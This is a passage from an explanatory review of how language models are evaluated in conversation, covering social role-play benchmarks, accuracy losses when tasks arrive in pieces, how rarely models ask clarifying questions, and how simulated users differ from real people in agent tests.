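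The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 40 characters and 90 scenarios like this one, then checked and edited the results. Each character has a job, a personality, values and a secret. Strangers know nothing about each other at the start, while friends, relatives and romantic partners know everything except the secrets. The players alternate for up to 20 turns. On each turn, a player can speak, make a gesture such as a smile, do something physical such as putting on music, do nothing, or leave.

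A judge then scores each player on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Question for the judge | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far did the player achieve their goal? | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | Did they act naturally and in character? | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge | Did they learn anything new and important? | 0 to 10 |
| Secret | Did they keep what they wanted to hide? | −10 to 0 |
| Relationship | Did the relationship get better or worse? | −5 to 5 |
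| Social rules | Did they break laws or norms? | −10 to 0 |
| Material benefits | Did they gain or lose financially? | −5 to 5 |

These dimensions measure things that Taboo can't. A buyer who gets the chair for $80 by insulting the seller would score well on the goal and badly on the relationship.

The judge was usually GPT-4, which was better at judging some dimensions than others. When models played the characters, its scores for goal completion correlated with people's at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but for secrets the correlation was only 0.22. People didn't always agree with each other either, so part of the difficulty is that reasonable judges differ about whether somebody was rude.

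GPT-4 was also the best player. It averaged 7.62 for goal completion, compared with 6.45 for GPT-3.5, 5.38 for Llama 2 and 4.10 for the smaller model MPT. The results depended on the partner. In one conversation, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played characters who had to find a mutual friend. Llama 2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's question. GPT-4 pointed this out, as a good conversation partner would, but they still didn't find the friend.

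Zhou and colleagues then had people play the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, sometimes with GPT-4 and sometimes with each other. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person. People scored about 6 out of 10 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85. Because the tasks were chosen for being hard for GPT-4, the comparison is biased against it, and the result is better evidence of where GPT-4 was weak than of how far behind it was overall. Even perfect play would not have earned both sides a 10 when their goals conflicted, since a chair can't sell for both $80 and $90.

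The transcripts show more about what went wrong. When GPT-4 wanted to buy something for $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so any bargaining pushed the price above its target. People opened at about $400. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it kept rephrasing what the other player had said before answering. Clark and Schaefer rank a paraphrase as strong evidence of understanding, and people rarely need evidence that strong when negotiating a sale.

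In 2025, Haofei Yu and colleagues reported in *Sotopia-RL* that a model they had trained on these social tasks scored 7.17 for goal completion on the hard subset. This is higher than the human score from 2023, but the partners and the judge were different, so it doesn't show that the model bargains better than people. It does show that models can improve quickly at these tasks when researchers train them for it.

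### Whether models settle on shorter descriptions

Neither clembench nor SOTOPIA tests the best-known finding from the tangram experiments, that partners who keep referring to the same figures need fewer and fewer words. The clembench reference game has no repeated rounds between the same partners. The prompt for clembench's Taboo game tells the clue-giver to keep descriptions short, so a short clue may only show that the model follows instructions.

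In 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested this directly in *Talk Less, Interact Better*. They had models that can process images play repeated reference games, in which partners refer to the same pictures again and again. The models could often follow a partner whose descriptions got shorter. People also shorten their own descriptions without being asked, but only some of the models did so, and only when given heavy-handed prompts.

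This doesn't mean that the models couldn't form a shared name. A short name like "the ice skater" saves a human director effort, but a model doesn't get tired of repeating a long description. Developers also train models on ratings from people who often see a single answer and may prefer a full one. If so, the models' wordiness reflects what their training rewarded. It can still be a fault, because the other person has to read every word.

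A 2025 follow-up by Hua, Artzi and a colleague supports the idea that training matters. They trained models on examples of people settling on shorter expressions, and the models became significantly better at doing this. Testers can therefore treat it as a skill that language models can learn but that ordinary training had not produced.

Tests of overhearing are harder to interpret. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), by Zhengxiang Wang and colleagues, including Clark's collaborator Susan Brennan, tested seven models that process images and text. The models were given recorded conversations in which two people worked together to match objects over several rounds, and had to work out which objects the people meant. None improved consistently as they were given more rounds from the same pair, although the pair's earlier talk explained the names they used later.

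A model that can't learn from hearing "the rabbit" explained would have trouble joining a team that already has its own vocabulary. But Schober and Clark's human overhearers also did worse than the matchers who could speak, so the result is good evidence about how models follow other people's conversations but weaker evidence about how they would do in their own. As with the repeated games, researchers would need to rerun the test to know whether the result holds for the models of late 2026.

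### The toy-world objection

A critic could accept all these results and still say the games are too simple to matter. Haugeland said this of SHRDLU and its toy blocks, and SHRDLU was playing a dialogue game by Schlangen's definition. The blocks were the best-known example of a "micro-world", a term Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert introduced in 1972 for a small setting in which a program could learn to handle a problem.

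Haugeland wrote that the blocks approximate a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". He contrasted this kind of simplification with physics, where researchers can ignore friction when they study motion because it makes a small difference and they know where it comes in. He argued that researchers who leave out the complications of everyday life have nothing of common sense left to study.

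Schlangen's answer is to start with simple games and gradually remove restrictions such as typing and fixed scenes. He also ranks the goals, from lowest to highest, as reference, information, instruction and negotiation. If two models do equally well at a simple game, the better one is whichever does better at a more complex game. Researchers can then see how far a model progresses from the simple games towards the more complex ones.

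This answers Haugeland only if the path leads out of the toy world. Adding speech and moving blocks to SHRDLU would have made it harder to build, but its designer would still have decided in advance everything that could matter in a conversation, whereas Steff's friend had no such list. The clembench results also fit Schlangen's order poorly. GPT-5.4 scored 99 in English at negotiating how to divide up items, which should be near the top of that order, and 64 at Wordle.

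SOTOPIA is less of a toy world, since players can say anything and their characters have relationships and secrets. This makes it harder to score. A program can check whether somebody said "ugly", but a judge has to decide whether a remark hurt a friendship, and the judges agree only moderately.

Haugeland's objection is in one respect weaker against current models than against SHRDLU. SHRDLU's designer built it to work in a simulated world of blocks, so its success there was little evidence of wider ability. GPT-5.4 plays Taboo from rules given in a prompt, using knowledge of words that it acquired elsewhere. Its score is therefore some evidence of its general abilities, provided that its developers didn't train it on the game.

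Researchers have begun to train models on these games deliberately. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) describes an entry to the LM Playschool Challenge, which asks whether small models become better agents by learning from dialogue games. The final evaluation includes 1,272 hidden rounds similar to the public ones and another 360 from families of games that the entrants have not seen. Improvement on the unseen families would be some evidence that the skill transfers, at least to other games, whereas a model that improves only on the familiar kinds of round has learnt a particular micro-world.

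## Whether single-turn scores predict performance in interaction

Critics of single-turn benchmarks predict that models will do worse in conversation than their scores suggest, and that some will do much worse than others. Defenders can reply that the models with the best single-turn scores will also do best in conversation.

Both sides could be partly right. If every model's score fell by the same amount in conversation, users would notice, but the model with the best benchmark score would still be the right one to pick unless the order of the models changed. Even if two models scored the same in both settings, one might fail to use what the user said earlier while the other made unsupported assumptions. Lower scores in conversation don't by themselves show that the order changes or that models fail in different ways, so each claim needs its own evidence.

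### The same task in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that models score lower in conversation, and it was named an outstanding paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers split tasks from single-turn benchmarks into pieces to test a model on the same task with and without a conversation.

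One task is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add, one at a time, that he is playing against his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and then has to change its answer to five.

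Another language model plays the user and chooses which piece to reveal next, so if the model being tested asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the user can answer. The conversation ends when the tested model gives the right answer or the user has no more pieces to reveal. These rules are quite generous, because the model can make several attempts.

Laban and colleagues prepared 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing data in a sentence and summarising documents. They ran 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each task. In conversation, every model lost between a third and a half of its single-turn score, with an average loss of 39%.

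To check whether splitting the tasks had garbled them, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. Scores were about 95% of those for the original wording, so most of the loss came from receiving the information over several turns. In a smaller experiment, two models had trouble even when the user split the task into two messages.

Some tasks can be split across turns with little loss in performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document about as well when the user sent it two sentences at a time as when they had the whole document, presumably because a translator can handle most sentences without knowing what comes next. The maths problem is different because one late detail changes the whole answer.

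### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues also examined whether models became unable to do the tasks or just less consistent. They measured a model's aptitude on a task by the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which is roughly the gap between its best and worst runs. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, good and bad runs at the same task were 50 points apart.

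The loss of ability looks small partly because aptitude is defined as the 90th-percentile score. In four of the six kinds of task, an answer is either right or wrong. If a model solves one of these tasks in all ten single-turn runs but in only three of ten conversations, its 90th-percentile score is still 100, so its aptitude hasn't changed. A user who has only one conversation might reasonably say that the model can't do the task.

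In another experiment, the user restated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation, and the model made a final attempt. GPT-4o averaged 76.6 on four kinds of task, up from 59.1 without the restatement. But it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces with no conversation before them. The earlier exchange evidently hurt the model's performance even when the last message contained everything it needed.

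Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, guessed missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers. In Clark's terms, the models treated their guesses as common ground. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect everything they have said into one message and start again.

### Newer models and changing requests

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on newer models and the loss shrank only from 39% to 33%. The models improved most at writing Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

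*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests models on conversations in which the user's request changes. A user who wants a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or move on from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The researchers built each conversation backwards from a benchmark problem, so the user's last request was the original problem and the original answer still applied. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores when each kind of change happened twice.

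| What the user does | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once, in full | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Adds details later | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrects earlier details | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Moves on to a related task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 lost only a few points in maths and database queries when the user added details later. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 dropped from 92 to 71 in maths. GPT-5.5 may be better at putting the pieces together, but its conversation was also easier, because the user added details only twice and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which draw attention to what is new. Differences of a few points may also be due to chance, since each column is based on 50 to 200 problems.

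Requests were harder to follow when the user moved on to a related task than when the user added details. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details but 82% of the time after two changes of task. When the user restated the whole current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after changes of task rose from 65 to 75, recovering ten of the fifteen points it had lost. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from failing to keep track of the request.

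GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repair when the request kept changing. Tack and colleagues report that agents such as GPT-5.1 used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so these zeros are probably due more to the limit than to the agents misunderstanding the user.

Other tests suggest that the gap has narrowed for some strong models. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how personal assistants use evidence from a user's history, GPT-5's performance barely changed as the state of the conversation varied, while the open models got much worse.

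Training can close much of the gap in small models too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on tasks revealed in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7% after training that included delaying its answer in the early turns. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running summary instead of rereading a growing conversation. After training only on school maths, the models also improved on harder maths and on questions about long texts.

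These results weaken the idea that language models can't handle conversation, but someone who has only a single-turn score still can't tell whether the developer has done this kind of training. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later and may do better.

### How often models ask

In the split-task experiments, the user eventually supplies every detail whether or not the model asks. People often leave details out, so a good partner also has to notice what is missing.

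*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people who were teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for donations in online chats. The model was given a recorded conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next message. In one lesson, a student said they were the leader of their class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replied that this was great to hear and a big responsibility. On average, it was 77.5% less likely than people to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said.

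GPT-3.5 was continuing somebody else's conversation, which is the overhearer problem that Madureira and Schlangen describe. It could also ask follow-up questions when told to. In the emotional-support chats, a prompt encouraging them raised follow-ups from 11% of its messages to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters. The study also found that training on people's preferences between replies reduced this behaviour.

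*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares real chats between people and language models, from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays a booking assistant. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed fairly well with people's on a small sample.

| Share of messages | With a model as assistant | With a person as assistant |
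|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or gives clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified just as rarely as the models did. They may have had less need to ask, since hotel bookings are probably clearer than most chatbot requests, but the figures don't show that models ask less than people would in the same job.

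The corrections are better evidence that something is missing, since users corrected models about six times as often as they corrected human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of conversations began with a message that signalled a misunderstanding, such as a rewording of an earlier request, but after one such message, the next also signalled a misunderstanding 30% of the time.

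The researchers then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A model writes one reply to each message and is scored on whether it asks a question when the conversation seems to need one. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%. They did well when no question was needed but almost never asked one when it was. Some items are debatable, though. A model gets no credit for answering "What causes tailbone pain?" without asking for clarification, although many people would be happy with a list of causes.

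RIFTS is itself a single-turn benchmark, so it can't show whether a model asks the right questions or when it stops.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* with problems that lacked a known number of facts. For example, a model might have to identify an animal that can swim from a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. If it asks whether the animal has gills, a yes identifies the shark, but after a no it has to ask something else. In most of their problems, the model chooses a fact to ask about from a fixed list, gets a reliable answer, and decides whether to ask again or give its solution.

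GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models usually recognised that they needed more information but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them the true number only slightly improved their choice of which facts to ask for, and they often stopped asking too soon. Yet they solved the logic problems when they received the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle. These results support the second premise of the argument from use more directly than the split tasks do, because complete questions don't test the ability to ask for information.

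Huang and colleagues also point out that a correct final answer can hide poor questioning. In MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right before asking any questions. An interactive benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis could therefore give a high score to a model that guesses well.

How often models ask for clarification also depends on the situation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), users began with messages such as "I'm trying to find out the population of a city", and about 41% of the models' replies asked for clarification. By contrast, *ReqElicitGym* (2026) found that models interviewing users about what they wanted from a piece of software kept exploring new requirements and seldom clarified what the user had already said.

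*Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that users who have answered a model's questions may feel understood and check its answer less carefully, even when the answer is wrong.

### Members of the public and medical decisions

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance or see a doctor. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

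| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people using models did no better than the control group on either question. The models' knowledge clearly wasn't the limit, at least for naming conditions. Participants sometimes left important details out of their messages. In many conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant didn't name one at the end.

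This experiment is stronger evidence for the critics than the split tasks, because the users were real and the right answer would have mattered to somebody with those symptoms. The 94.9% score was a very poor predictor of how much the models would help the public. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the models, because people can ignore good advice from a doctor too, and it had no group that talked to one. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one that asked about missing symptoms might help people more.

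### Whether the order of the models changes

Someone choosing between models needs to know which is best, rather than how much all their scores drop. Laban et al. and Tack et al. published enough scores to compare how the models rank in the two settings. The table gives rank correlations calculated from those scores, where 1 means the same order.

| Scores | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
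| Laban and colleagues, average of the five kinds of task that every model did | 15 | 0.90 |
| The same, but only the ten models with the best single-turn scores | 10 | 0.66 |
| Laban and colleagues, Python functions | 15 | 0.95 |
| Laban and colleagues, calls to software tools | 15 | 0.54 |
| Tack and colleagues, web search | 9 | 0.98 |
| Tack and colleagues, database queries | 9 | 0.21 |

In the study that critics cite most, the ranking of models hardly changed between single-turn tests and conversation. Models scored much lower in conversation, but their scores fell by similar proportions, so the weak ones stayed at the bottom and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained among the best. In the web-search results, every model did worse when the request kept changing, but only Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.1 swapped places in the ranking.

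The order is less stable among strong models, which are the ones people usually choose between. On calls to software tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.4 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0 with the full instructions. When the instructions came in pieces, Claude scored 33.3 and Llama 71.0. Single-turn scores can't predict much when nearly all the models are close to the maximum.

The low figure for database queries is weaker evidence against single-turn tests. Tack and colleagues used only 100 queries, and eight of the nine models scored between 72 and 80 on the single-turn version. The models' order would probably have changed with a different 100 queries.

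Speech models show a clearer reversal, though in a small sample. *SCB* (2026) compared four commercial systems that listen and talk. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest when the systems heard the whole problem at once, with 85%, but fell to 55% when the problem came in pieces. GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70% to 76.6%, the highest score of the four on problems given in pieces.

*TurnWise* (2026) explains why such reversals aren't more common. It found that a model's overall score in a multi-turn chat test could depend mostly on how well it answers single messages, especially if its single-turn answers were very good or very bad. Measuring the effect of conversation itself requires comparing each model with its own single-turn performance, and even GPT-5 Chat did worse by that comparison. A ranking by total score can therefore agree closely with a single-turn ranking while hiding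 differences in how well models handle conversation.

### Benchmarks, games and user votes

The studies above use the same tasks in two settings, but others compare different kinds of test. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), including Schlangen, gave eight open models two large sets of questions and seven of the clembench games.

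Larger models generally did better on both the question sets and the games, which supports the case for benchmarks. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are about the same size, scored similarly on the question sets and very differently on copying a picture and keeping track of what a partner knows. Momentè and colleagues conclude that games distinguish models better. However, a larger spread in scores isn't always more informative, because it can also reflect how well models follow formatting rules.

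The researchers also tested the models on particular mental abilities. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both the question sets and the games, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games. This fits the idea that conversation draws on additional abilities, but the study had only eight models. With so few, a correlation is significant only if at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of models rank in the same order on both tests. One ability could reach that threshold and another just miss it with little difference between them. Momentè and colleagues call this part of the analysis speculative.

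Video game scores also tend to correlate with scores on standard tests. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with scores on maths and coding benchmarks, and scores on Ace Attorney, a courtroom story game, correlated strongly with scores on a language benchmark. But neither game involves a conversation partner who can misunderstand the player.

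Scores on fixed prompts can also closely match users' votes. *WildBench* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to grade replies to 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat. For the top models, the results correlated at up to 0.98 with ratings based on visitors' votes at the site now called LM Arena. But visitors to such sites often stop after one exchange, so their votes may largely compare first replies. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a fixed test can predict what happens when people keep talking to a model.

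General competence probably explains much of the agreement between different kinds of test, as it may in the results of Desai and colleagues. The agreement is good enough for picking a model from a group of mixed ability, but less useful for choosing between two strong models or finding out what a model needs to improve.

### Different failures behind similar scores

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 configurations of recent models on long, scripted conversations in Chinese, with 12 to 76 turns and the user's messages fixed in advance. The best configuration, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its final replies. The tasks were chosen partly for their difficulty and have no single-turn version, so this figure doesn't show how much the conversations themselves lowered performance.

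Scores by task type are more informative than totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same total, 71.7 and 71.6. On tasks where the user kept changing prices or other details, Gemini scored 53.8 and Claude 83.4. On tasks where the model had to connect a word like "it" to something mentioned many turns earlier, Gemini scored 76.6 and Claude 49.9. On this evidence, Claude would be the better choice for a shop whose prices change constantly.

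Some of these failures would also appear in single-turn tests. In one task, the user mentions early on that their sofa is covered in cat hair and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. Grok 4.5 took the cat into account and avoided lilies because they are poisonous to cats, but it recommended other flowers that are poisonous too. A single question about which flowers are safe for cats might have revealed part of that problem.

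Gemini's trouble with prices is harder to find that way, because it involves the model's own earlier replies. After the user changed a price several times, Gemini reported an outdated one. Ye and colleagues found that its earlier replies had kept old values in the conversation. Removing a model's earlier replies reduced this kind of mistake, but keeping them helped models remember details like the cat, so removal isn't a general fix.

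## Whether a simulated partner is enough

Most research on how models handle conversation uses a program to play the user. In the split-task experiments, another language model revealed the snowball problem piece by piece, and in clembench a copy of the model guesses from the model's clues. The study of medical decisions instead had members of the public talk to the models. If programs are easier to talk to than people, many interactive tests make models look better at conversation than they are.

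### Kinds of partner

The simplest simulated partner is a script. Tack and colleagues fix in advance which details the user will add, correct or replace at each turn, and a program writes each change as a message. But a good question from the model gets an answer only if the script was about to cover that point anyway.

A rule-based partner reacts to the model, but it can deal only with replies its designer anticipated. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) recounts that before language models, researchers gave a simulated user a goal and a list of pending actions, and used rules to pick the next one. The Game Master in Wordle similarly follows rules when it reports which letters are right.

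In self-play, copies of a model can misunderstand each other, but a clue that works on a copy may puzzle someone with different habits. A tester can instead instruct a separate model to play a role, such as a customer who wants a refund. Testers can also recruit people or study those who already use the model for their own purposes.

The table compares these partners on what Austin, Searle and Clark would expect a partner to contribute. Uptake here covers both understanding a message and deciding whether to go along with it.

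| Partner | Purposes | Common ground built in the exchange | Uptake | Who answers for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | The designer's, fixed for every turn | The script can refer back only to its own messages | None | Nobody |
| Rules | A goal the designer sets | A record of the facts the rules cover | Only of replies the rules cover | Nobody |
| Copy of the model | The goal of the game | Yes, between partners with the same background | Yes | Nobody |
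| Model playing a user | The goal in its instructions | Yes | Yes, though often too willingly | Nobody |
| Recruited person | Usually the goal in their instructions | Yes | Yes | Usually nobody, as nothing real is at stake |
| Person with a real request | Their own | Yes | Yes | The user, and whoever deployed the model |

Recruited people fall short of real users too. Someone paid to ask for a flight to Seattle doesn't want to go there, so in Clark's terms they are also acting on two layers. A sceptic would add that a language model has no purposes, only instructions. Testers can mostly leave that question aside and use experiments to measure whether the partner makes the same demands on the model being tested as a person would.

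### How simulated users behave

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, in which a model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. Another model plays the customer, following written instructions, and at the end a program checks whether the company's database is in the right state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. Three separate groups of them worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The study then compared these people with 31 simulators, of which GPT-4o was fairly typical.

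| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they come from word lists and pattern matching, but the transcripts show the same tendencies. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a real one would write something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When things went wrong, some people wrote "This is ridiculous", while simulators politely tried something else.

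Other studies have also found that simulated users give more information than people do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that people's first messages in real chatbot conversations covered 56% of what they wanted on average, compared with 70 to 77% for ordinary models playing users. In an Othello study, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated players were more likely than people to name exact squares on the board. The simulation also did not reproduce the pattern the researchers had found when people thought aloud.

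Of these differences, vagueness probably matters most for testing. If a simulated customer supplies every detail at the start, the agent has nothing to ask, so the test can't show whether it would have noticed missing information. A simulator that is far too polite can still test this.

Simulated users also slip out of their role. In one of Naous and colleagues' tests, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer about 61% of the time. A person might guess too, but someone who asks a real question in Searle's sense doesn't know the answer.

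### How far scores shift

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The agent scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators Zhou and colleagues tried than with people. It scored lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the instructions rather than to greater realism.

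Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report a larger gap for GPT-5.5, from 63.6% with people to between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading models as customers. However, their figure with people is identical to the one for GPT-5.2. If they took it from the earlier study, some of the gap reflects GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

A second experiment with people found a smaller average difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 shopping tasks. They chose three tasks at each success level, from zero to five successes in five runs with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

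That average combines groups with different success rates. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Within the second group, it succeeded least often with people aged 55 and over, at 33.4%. A simulator can therefore estimate the agent's success rate almost exactly for one group of customers and be off by more than ten percentage points for another.

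Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks, because 30.8% of the tasks that had always failed with the simulator succeeded with people. Some of that improvement would be expected with any new customer, though, because a task can fail five times partly through bad luck and would then go better in new conversations.

The causes of failure differed as well. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged that the customer was the main cause in 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. People misunderstood things or did only part of what the instructions asked. Noticing and resolving such problems is a large part of grounding, so a test with very obedient customers gives an agent less chance to show that skill.

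Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. GPT-4o's success rate on all 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 passed between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, depending on which of four models acted as the user. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from tests that used the same simulator.

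### Whether simulated users rank models as people do

Both τ-bench experiments had people talk to only one agent, so they can't show whether simulation ranks agents incorrectly. The best evidence on this is more favourable to simulation. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for help with maths problems or with writing a document, and rated them. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model did the rating.

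When the simulated users had only basic information about each person, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's for maths and 0.55 for documents. They also wrote nearly 90 words per message in maths, where people wrote about 16. Dou and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a profile of each person, covering habits such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

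A simulated partner is good enough for a rough ranking, with some reservations. The profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulator had to match, so a tester would need to collect human conversations first. In the document task, people gave most models similar ratings and rated only the two Phi-3 models lower, so the correlation there may largely reflect how easy those two were to tell apart from the rest.

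### Training more realistic users

Telling a model to behave more like a person can make it resemble people less. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings made GPT-5-mini more human in some ways but lowered its overall resemblance to the participants from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Larger models don't solve the problem either. On the test in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 imitated users hardly any better than a small model not trained for the task.

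Naous and colleagues suspected that training models to be good assistants makes them bad at playing the user. They took a model without that training and taught it to predict the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, kept to its role much better than GPT-4o. When it played the user in maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played both parts.

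The lower score isn't necessarily the more accurate one, because no people did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also left out more of the necessary information and added more demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. As a τ-bench customer, it was less like the human participants than GPT-4o was, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Similarly, *HumanLM* (2026) did best on human-likeness in a study with 111 participants, but the version that Zhou and colleagues tested came last in their main comparison.

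UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues released in October 2026, is designed to sound like a person and stick to the task. They first trained it on real users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector of simulated users. They kept training the detector as well. When they froze the detector instead, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled that detector but hardly any others.

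In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counts as valid if it covers at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as switching roles, and fools at least one of three detectors. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2% were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's share fell to 12.6% on tasks with seven parts. Requiring a conversation to fool only one detector is lenient, because a detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 could still usually recognise it.

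A simulated user's resemblance to people is useful only if it leads to better models or better conclusions about them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether it leads to better models. They trained copies of a small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and 283 participants compared the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing model beat the untrained original in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%.

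On a separate set of written tasks, the second assistant's advantage was largest in creative writing and role play, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. This makes sense, because a maths answer is right or wrong regardless of the user.

Phan and colleagues went further and trained their simulator on the unsent thoughts that Jin and colleagues had collected, as well as on awkward habits such as refusing to clarify or repeatedly changing what counts as good enough. Agents that practised with this simulator did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents that practised with GPT-5.5, but the experiment doesn't yet show that they would do better with people.

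### The case for simulation

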